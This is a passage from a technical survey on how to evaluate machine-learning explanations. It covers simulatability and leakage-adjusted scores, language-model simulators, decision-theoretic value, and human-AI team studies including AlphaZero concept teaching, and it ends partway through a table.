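L_sim is the student's loss in predicting the teacher's outputs. L_expl measures how far the student's own explanations differ from the teacher's, and β sets the weight of that difference. The inner problem is to train a student on a given style of explanation, and the outer problem is to find the style whose student performs best when tested without explanations. Training a new student for every small change in φ would take too long, so the method alternates between one training step for the student and one adjustment to the explanations, leaving the teacher unchanged.

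In the test on film reviews, the teacher had 48 attention heads, each with its own weights for the words. Tuning set how much each head counted towards the highlights, and most ended up with no influence. With 500 training reviews, the tuned highlights raised the student's accuracy from 81.7% to 91.5%, with a delta of 0.47. The best untuned method reached 84.8%, with a delta of 0.83. With 2,000 reviews, untuned attention from the teacher's last layer came within 1.4 points of the tuned version. The gains were smaller on photographs, where tuning raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.1% with 2,250 training photographs and was no better than averaging all the heads with 9,000.

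Part of the advantage may come from the extra cases in the outer problem, because the tuned explanations carry information about the teacher's outputs on cases the other students never see. A researcher who repeats the method should keep a third set of cases for the final score.

Withholding explanations at test time matters even more when a program optimises them. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier system that supplied explanations for the test cases and sometimes learned to encode the label by highlighting only punctuation or common words.

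The evidence about people concerns how closely the tuned explanations resemble human ones, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. On film reviews, the tuned highlights matched the passages that people had marked more closely than any untuned method's highlights did (an AUC of 0.73, against 0.68 for the next best). Three volunteers also ranked the tuned explanations of photographs as closest to how they would explain the same decision. None of the volunteers tried to predict what the classifier would do.

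### Rehearsing a study with a machine

In practice, people often have the explanation in front of them when they make a decision. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, therefore give their simulator, which they call an agent, everything a study participant would see, including the explanation of each test case. They train the agent on examples of the participant's task with correct answers, and then test it. They propose this as a cheap way to choose which explanation methods to evaluate in an expensive study with people.

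The agent had three tasks. The first was to predict the complex model's output, and the second was to decide whether raising one input would raise that output. The third was to detect whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced the actual ages of a tenth of high earners. Besides LIME and SHAP, the explanations included Anchors, which gives a rule sufficient to determine a prediction, and the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM).

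| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Effect of raising an input | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Detect faulty data | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

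The human results for the first task come from an earlier study. For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people per explanation, who answered 15 practice and 15 test questions.

Large differences between explanations in the agent's results also appeared in people's results, but small ones did not. In the second task, SHAP helped the agent slightly, while people did worse with it than with no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. The gains also differed in size, with LIME's delta in the second task at 0.01 for the agent and 0.60 for people. The agent's score measures whether the explanation contains the answer, but many people could not find it there.

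The best explanation method also changed with the task. LIME was far ahead in the second task and far behind in the third, so a ranking from one task does not reliably predict the ranking in another.

Given one record and its SHAP explanation, the agent detected the faulty data 63% of the time, but with 1,000 records it was always right. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their participants charts of 1,000 records.

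LIME's perfect score in the first task probably reflects leakage. LIME fits a simple model that sums contributions from the inputs, so the agent could add up those contributions instead of learning how the complex model behaves. The agent was right 94% of the time after only 16 training examples.

### Adjusting for label leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to separate what an explanation conveys from what it gives away. Their simulator is a language model, T5, which they train to predict the complex model's outputs from the input and the explanation together. During training they randomly withhold one or the other, so that the simulator can also work with either alone. For each test case they record whether it is right

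- with the input and the explanation (b = 1 if right, 0 if wrong)
- with the input alone (a)
- with the explanation alone (k).

If the simulator can name the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

LAS₁ = average of (b − a) over cases with k = 1,

LAS₀ = average of (b − a) over cases with k = 0,

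LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose the clinic's program writes explanations for 100 patients, with these invented results:

| Explanations | Cases | Right without | Right with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 15 | 13 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 93 | 0.18 |

Errors fall from 25 to 7, a delta of 0.28, but LAS is only (0.25 − 0.10)/2 = 0.075. The whole gain comes from explanations that reveal the output, while the others slightly reduce the simulator's accuracy.

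Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, because a good reason often points to the answer. In their tests, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked on the commonsense questions of CoS-E, and about 97% leaked on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

Such high rates make the score unstable. If 97 explanations in 100 leak, the other three determine half of LAS, and one more correct prediction among them raises it by 0.17. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do. The definition of leaking is also loose. On a question with three possible answers, a simulator that guesses from a meaningless explanation is right a third of the time, and each correct guess counts as a leak. Reporting the gains for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, with the number of cases in each group, avoids the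 instability and exposes the effect of the loose definition.

Models that chose an answer and then explained it scored higher on this measure than models that wrote the explanation first. The explanations from one of them scored about as high as those written by people. Hase and colleagues also trained models to help the simulator while penalising leakage, which raised the score in some settings.

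### Language models as simulators

T5 had to learn each task from thousands of examples. A newer language model can read the instructions, a few examples and the explanations in a prompt and start predicting at once. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used this approach to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal activity in terms of recurring themes. A theme might appear in the prompt as the five words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

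1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts without any explanation.

One study ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars, which no study with people could match. Because scores from different datasets and classifiers are not comparable, the study ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Non-negative matrix factorisation also came first in tests with two Gemini models.

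However, the explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator could see the real class names, such as "surgeon" or "dentist". They clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". The researchers suspected that, when the simulator saw the real names, it was classifying the texts by itself. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the methods in the same order. Agreement among three language models is weak evidence that people would, since the models may all take the same shortcuts.

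### The shortcut and the leak

In a 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues found much the same ranking and then investigated the shortcut. They extended the test to highlighted words and written rationales, and used four smaller language models as simulators. Three of the simulators did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse.

The most revealing result came from simulators that received only the task description and the class names. They had no examples of the classifier's behaviour and no explanations, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. If a is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors, then

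score = a/2 + b/2.

A simulator that always gives the true label matches all of the classifier's correct outputs (a = 1) and none of its errors (b = 0), so it scores 0.5, the average of the two. A score of 0.7 requires a + b = 1.4, and since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4. The simulator that scored 0.7 without any information about the classifier therefore gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it missed a tenth of the correct outputs, it must have matched half of the errors.

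This is probably because some texts are ambiguous or mislabeled, and different language models misclassify them in the same way. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't judge the explanations from a score of 0.7 on such a dataset without comparing it with the score for class names alone.

Other results fit the idea that simulators mostly solve the task themselves. For one classifier of professional biographies, singular value decomposition described the concept for dentists with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a sparse autoencoder gave "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on that set of professions. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues add that none of this proves that simulators ignore the explanations.

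Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. The researchers built a baseline, "classes-as-concepts", whose only concept for each class is its name. From this, the simulator can learn that Class_0 goes with "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. When the names were hidden, this baseline beat every concept method they tested. Banning class names from the explanations would not be enough, because a word such as "scalpel" reveals the class just as well. The clear gains in the original *ConSim* tests also occurred when names were hidden, so its ranking may partly reflect how well each method's words identify the class.

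Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers

- include many cases that the complex model gets wrong, because on the others a simulator can succeed by knowing the right answer
- include a baseline that only leaks the label, and distrust any ranking that this baseline wins
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each
- repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each gain along with its significance
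- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot already solve.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and had probably been trained on similar tasks. A larger model that reasons might make better use of explanations, but it might also solve the tasks more easily and need the explanations even less.

### When two tests disagree

Hong and Roth (2026) compared six kinds of explanation on the same test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulator, GPT-5-mini, then received a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain in the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

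| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 |

Single words gave the simulator too little context, and adding them to the sentence reduced the simulator's gain. Fluent rewriting did not help either. Hong and Roth also tested another simulator, DeepSeek-R1, on one of the three models, and it too gained most from written reasoning.

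Much of that gain also appears when the reasoning is used to predict the answers of other models. Reasoning by Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning can also reveal the answer to the second question. In one published example, the reasoning mentions that the passage does not discuss a certain office, and the second question asks when that office was founded. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

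Hong and Roth also ran a version of the student test, in which a smaller model trained with or without the explanations and then answered new questions without them. Only written reasoning consistently helped the student. The rank correlation between the gains in the two tests was strongest for written reasoning and weak or negative for the highlighted sentences and words. They conclude that an explanation can help a simulator that has it at hand without helping a student learn.

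That is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each is based on six pairs of numbers (three models, each scored two ways), and a rank correlation from six pairs has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to occur by chance. The correlations also compare how the two tests rank models within one kind of explanation, whereas a researcher choosing among explanations needs to know whether the tests rank the explanations the same way.

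The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on simulatability, faithfulness, agreement with human annotations and complexity, adjusting for the greater number of words in phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but single words did best on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the researcher deletes the highlighted text. Another experiment trained language models to improve one measure of the faithfulness of their reasoning, and the gains often failed to carry over to other measures. A high score on one of these tests therefore does not reliably indicate high scores on the others.

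### Descriptions of neurons and features

A similar test can score a description of one part of a network, such as a neuron or a feature. A neuron is a unit whose activation rises and falls as the network reads a text, and a feature is a pattern of activity that a second program extracts from many neurons. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of writing such descriptions, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The researcher runs a large collection of texts through the network and picks those that activate the neuron most. A larger language model then reads these texts, with the activation for each word, and describes what they have in common.

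To score the description, Bills and colleagues gave it to a language model that had not seen the activations. This simulator predicted the neuron's activation for each word of other texts, and the score was the correlation, r, between the predicted and actual activations. Take an invented neuron and the sentence "The dentist cleaned her teeth":

| | The | dentist | cleaned | her | teeth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
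| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 9 | |
| Predicted from "dentistry" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "occupations" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

This score can be converted into a delta. Let the starting point be a simulator that predicts the neuron's average activation for every word, and let the loss be the squared error after rescaling the predictions to fit the activations as well as possible. Then

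δ = 1 − r².

The description "dentistry" has a delta of 0.04, and "occupations" has a delta of 0.71. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the squared error.

The simulator has the description at test time, but if the test uses new texts, a general description cannot leak the activation for a particular word. If those texts include only the strongest activations, a description can score well while missing everything that activates the neuron weakly. For their own feature descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample from the whole range of activations and give extra weight to the rare strong ones.

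A low score may mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things, so that no short description fits, or that the language model missed the pattern. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that highlighting the activations often leads to descriptions as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". A feature may activate on one word because of another word earlier in the text. One of their methods traces these causes and shows the language model only the relevant words. Another derives the description from the network's weights, without a language model or a collection of texts. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, its descriptions scored at least as well as those from existing methods when a language model rated how well they fitted.

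## Tests in which people receive the explanation

Studies with people cost far more than tests with machines, so it helps to know beforehand how much any explanation could improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calculates this using decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of all the information she has.

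### How much anyone could gain

The calculation needs an *action* to choose, a *state* of the world that the decision-maker doesn't know, and a *utility*, u(a, s), which scores each action a in each state s. It also needs the *prior*, the probability of each state before she knows anything about the case. In the main example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is better when the probability of disease is above 0.5.

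The ideal decision-maker knows how often each state occurs with each possible set of facts. Given the facts v, she works out the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score is

R(V) = average over v of [the highest expected u(a, s) that any action a achieves, given v].

A decision-maker with no facts about individual cases must take the same action every time, and her score is R(∅). With the full records, X, her score is R(X). Guo and colleagues define the *theoretical value* of an explanation as R(X) − R(∅).

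Suppose the clinic's receptionist can double-book appointments. Under an invented scoring rule, she gains a point if she double-books and the first patient misses the appointment, loses a point if both patients turn up, and scores nothing if she doesn't double-book.

| Patients | Number | Expected to miss | Points if she double-books them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, morning | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Young, afternoon | 25 | 3 | −19 |
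| Older, morning | 25 | 3 | −19 |
| Older, afternoon | 25 | 20 | 15 |

Double-booking everyone would lose 8 points, so without the records the best policy is to double-book nobody and score 0. With the records, the ideal decision-maker double-books the young morning patients and the older afternoon patients and scores 30, so the theoretical value is 30 points per 100 patients.

This value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision and the records. Guo and colleagues consider that an advantage, since the value shows whether a task is worth studying. If the records rarely changed the best action, no explanation of them could help much. For the biopsy decision, which they modelled on hospital data, the theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without records.

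One way to compare explanation methods is to calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation, Z, but without the record. For the biopsy decision, the ideal decision-maker would do better with only examples of similar patients than with only the output of LIME or SHAP, and much better with the record itself than with any of these explanations.

A researcher can easily overestimate the score an ideal decision-maker would get. If every record in the data is different, each one seems to determine its outcome exactly, so the ideal decision-maker appears never to make a mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar records and check that the ideal score holds up on records they set aside.

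### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Explanation methods usually compute an explanation from the model's inputs and its prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. They use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about comparing sources of information, but the argument also works in plain steps:

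1. Suppose she has the inputs, the prediction and the explanation, and follows the best strategy for using all three.
2. Now take the explanation away. She can compute it again from the inputs and the prediction and follow the same strategy. She takes the same actions and gets the same score, so the explanation cannot have raised the best score available to her.
3. The explanation cannot have lowered that score either, because she was free to ignore it.

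The best possible score is therefore the same with and without the explanation. For the same reason, the prediction itself cannot raise that score if she has all the model's inputs. Explanations from methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, cannot raise it either, because random numbers contain no information about the patient.

The proof doesn't apply if the explanation reveals an input that the receptionist could not otherwise see. It also assumes that she knows how often each kind of patient misses an appointment. A real receptionist does not know this, and a program trained on thousands of records may have found patterns that she has too little data to notice.

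If people can see all the inputs and the prediction, an explanation can improve their decisions only by making up for their own limits. Guo and colleagues describe people who misread the facts and people who judge the probabilities correctly but then choose badly. An explanation can help both. Someone who knows nothing about how the facts relate to the outcome, or how reliable the model is, has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation, so the explanation has to give the missing information directly, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

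*Usable information*, also called V-information, is the amount by which a set of facts reduces the lowest error that a limited recipient can reach. V is the set of models that the recipient can apply, much like the hypothesis class in the definition of delta. The error is the log loss, which penalises a model most when it gave the true outcome a very low probability. If the explanation is an extra input and the target model is the best in its class both before and after receiving it, e(M) − e(M′) under this loss is the usable information that the explanation adds.

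Computation can create usable information about the outcome even though it can't create ordinary information about it. A receptionist might have time to read only one fact about each patient. Age alone doesn't help her, because 23 of the 50 young patients and 23 of the 50 older ones miss their appointments, and time of day alone doesn't help for the same reason. If the program combines the two into a note such as "risky time for this age", she can score all 30 points, although the note contains nothing that was not already in the record. But the note also nearly gives her the program's prediction, so her score would not show that she had learned how age and time interact.

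### How much is left for a person to gain

People already use some of the information in the records. To measure how much, Guo and colleagues collect the decisions people make without the explanation, A, and calculate R(A), the score the ideal decision-maker could achieve if she saw only those decisions. The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A).

Suppose the receptionist has noticed that young patients miss morning appointments but not that older ones miss afternoon appointments. She double-books the 25 young morning patients and scores 15. Someone who saw only her decisions could score at most 15, by following them, so the human-complementary value is 30 − 15 = 15.

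The *behavioural value* is the difference between people's average score with the explanation and their average score without it. If the explanation leads the receptionist to double-book 15 of the older afternoon patients, she can expect 12 to miss their appointments and 3 to come. The behavioural value is then 9 points, or 60% of what was left to gain.

These comparisons help a researcher work out why a gain is small. The task may leave little room for improvement, people may already know what the explanation contains, or they may fail to use it. Guo and colleagues found an example of the third, using a language model in place of a person. The language model had to decide whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of three internal features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised the language model's accuracy by only 0.02, and five descriptions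 raised it by 0.04.

People can exceed the ideal score computed from the records if they know things that the records leave out. The receptionist, for example, may know that a patient has just started a new job. To check for such knowledge, the researcher adds people's unaided decisions to the records and sees whether the ideal score rises.

### Highlighting random words

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published studies. In one, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. The complex model, a linear classifier, was right on 87% of the test reviews. Each worker judged 20 reviews with one kind of help, and 80 workers received each kind.

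The table shows how much three additions raised the accuracy of workers who also saw the model's prediction. The heatmap highlights the ten words with the largest weights in the model, using darker shades for larger weights. The examples are two similar reviews from the training data, and the random heatmap highlights randomly chosen words.

| Shown with the prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval | Approximate accuracy | Delta |
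|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 62% | |
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 72% | 0.74 |
| Examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 | 70% | 0.79 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 69% | 0.82 |

The gains and intervals come from Guo and colleagues, but the starting accuracy of 62% combines two other sources. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, give an accuracy of 51.1% for workers without help, and Lai and Tan report that predictions alone improved accuracy by a relative 21% or so. Combining these figures gives an accuracy of 61.8%, or an error of 0.382. The heatmap reduces the error to 0.282, so delta is 0.282/0.382, or 0.74. Measured against workers without help, delta would be 0.58, but about half of that improvement comes from the prediction.

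The random heatmap produced 70% of the real heatmap's gain, although it contained no information about which words influenced the model. If the study had compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap, the whole ten-point gain might have been mistaken for evidence that people had learned from that information. With the random heatmap as the baseline, delta is about 0.90. Chance could explain even the remaining three-point gap. Each group made about 1,600 judgements, which gives a margin of error of slightly more than three points, and the true margin is larger because each worker's answers are related. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, a study would need at least 3,600 judgements, or 180 workers, per group.

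Highlighting may have made the prediction look better supported, so that workers accepted it more often. Suppose workers accept the model's answer with the same probability whether it is right or wrong. On a yes/no task, their accuracy then rises by

(2p − 1) × the rise in acceptance,

where p is the model's accuracy. With p at 0.87, a rise in acceptance from 66% to 75% would produce the whole gain from the random heatmap. A rise to 79% would produce the gain from the real one.

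Lai and Tan's other results support this interpretation. Telling workers that the model was highly accurate had a similar effect to showing them explanations. Workers were also more likely to trust the model when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even one that described the accuracy as poor. However, they did trust correct predictions somewhat more than incorrect ones.

### Learning from the model or copying it

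When a model is more accurate than the people it advises, they can improve just by following all of its advice. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies have found a benefit under these conditions. Bansal and colleagues collected examples from earlier research on explanations, and the differences below are calculated from their figures.

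| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Delta | Delta from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| House prices (average miss) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The house prices come from an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which online workers estimated prices with the help of regression models. The workers would have done better by copying the model's estimates, even though a delta of 0.70 looks like a substantial benefit. Copying would have been better in every other row too. None of these deltas measures what the explanation contributed, because the person working alone had neither the prediction nor the explanation.

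Bansal and colleagues ran a study on cases where the model was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In every group that had the model's help, participants did better than either people or the model alone. But explanations added no significant benefit for participants who could already see how confident the model was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, as happens when people accept more of the model's answers without getting better at judging them.

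When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer and book reviews, the gains from explanations ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Explanations that highlighted the evidence for both possible answers made people slightly worse at judging beer reviews (a 95% interval of −0.03 to −0.01). Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study, though they already had the results when they made this argument.

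Researchers can prevent gains from copying by choosing yes/no test cases so that the model is right on exactly half of them. Then 2p − 1 in the formula for acceptance is zero, and accepting the model's answers more often does not raise accuracy. But people may notice that the model is poor and trust it less than they would in ordinary use. Researchers who want realistic cases can instead report accuracy separately for the cases where the model is right and those where it is wrong.

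### Setting up the comparison

To tell what an explanation contributes, a study with people needs:

- random assignment, so that the groups do not differ in skill or motivation except by chance
- a group without the explanation that sees everything else, including the prediction and the model's confidence if the other groups see them
- a group with a sham explanation, such as random highlights, that looks like the real one
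- test cases that participants have not studied
- a way to detect copying. If the aim is to teach people something, they should take the test without the prediction or the explanation. If the aim is to help them decide, they can keep both, but the researcher should report the model's right and wrong cases separately.

The tests that gave the engineer a rule list and the students a decision set had no comparison group without that information. Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. Hong and Roth followed this approach in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which includes a study with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

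| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Delta is 0.95. The gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth mention no group that answered in both phases without explanations, so the gain could also come from practice or from a second look at the questions. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, so the explanations would have looked far more successful if the researchers had only asked participants how well they understood the model.

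The participants' comments show how explanations could mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades people without helping them predict the model's answer. They also saw participants change correct predictions to incorrect ones because of such details.

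Language models given the same kind of test gained much more from explanations than people did. Their accuracy rose by about 0.15 for the stronger model and 0.30 for the weaker one, averaged over explanations from three models. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the language models could decline to answer and explanations may have led the weaker one to answer more often. Without explanations, it was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes/no questions, which is worse than guessing. On questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, so its gain is a poor estimate of theirs.

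### Results from 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of people working with AI, covering 74 papers that report 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. (Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a review of 370 studies.) The review included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

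The review uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on which tasks people and AI each do well.

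Vaccaro and colleagues found that people combined with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). For example, in a test with photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a test with fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The deltas relative to people alone, which are ratios of error rates, are 0.53 and 0.69, but the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone only in the bird test. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

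The finding about explanations is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide, because experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks, participants and AI systems from those without. The results varied enormously, so an average near zero could conceal benefits in some experiments and harm in others. In a preprint of the review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues report signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone. The advantage of 0.64 may therefore be too high, as may the gains over people alone in published studies.

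In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that explanations might help when participants learn the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

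| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Hedges' g against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This is plausible because feedback would let people learn that, say, a certain kind of highlighting tends to accompany mistakes. But although the estimated effect is positive, the true effect could still be zero, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. A researcher could test the idea by randomly assigning participants to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. Scoring early and late cases separately would also show learning that would be lost in an average over the whole session. Only three of the ten papers with feedback examined how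 people's use of the AI changed over time.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Most of these experiments test whether people make better decisions while the AI is advising them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn something from a model and use it later without its help. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

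The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They called these patterns concepts and found chess positions that illustrated each one. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of its positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

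Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They chose a move in each puzzle without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. They chose moves in new puzzles based on the same concepts, again without help.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.58 |
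| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 0.85 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 0.71 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defence around the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

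The study meets several of the conditions for a good test. The grandmasters had not seen the final puzzles, and the researchers had assigned the puzzles to phases at random. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, and they did not have AlphaZero's answer to copy.

However, the study had no control group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but consider it less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. They had included a suitable control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero. That model improved much less after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games than on positions that illustrated a concept. A second group of strong players could have studied random positions in the same way,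 though there are very few players at this level to recruit.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with these counts, a standard error calculated across concepts in the usual way would be at least 0.32. The 95% interval would then run from 0.16 to 1.54 at its narrowest. That still suggests a real improvement, but with only four puzzles per concept, a few hard puzzles in the first phase could account for much of the gain.

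A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the reference answers are the complex model's outputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. These answers counted as failures, although the players may have learned the idea without trusting it enough to play it.

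## Weighing accuracy against comprehensibility

People can learn only part of what a complex model has found, so whoever puts a model to use may have to choose between one that is more accurate and one that people can follow. Discussions of this choice often merge three quantities:

- the accuracy of the best simple model that exists
- the accuracy that a simple model actually reaches, for example after receiving information from a complex model
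- how well people can follow that simple model.

Delta depends only on the accuracy reached within one hypothesis class. A delta of 0.5 for trees with 200 questions would mean that the information halved the trees' mistakes, even if nobody could understand the trees before or after.

### Drawing the trade-off

A researcher has to repeat the measurement for several hypothesis classes to see how accuracy changes with complexity. Suppose the clinic does this for trees of increasing depth, where depth is the largest number of questions a tree uses for any one patient. The table below shows mistakes per 100 patients, and all its numbers are invented. The large program makes 10 mistakes per 100 patients. A real clinic would not know the figures for the best possible tree.

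| Depth | Most questions in the whole tree | Mistakes, best possible tree | Mistakes, ordinary tree | Mistakes, informed tree | Delta | Receptionist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 0.96 | 98% |
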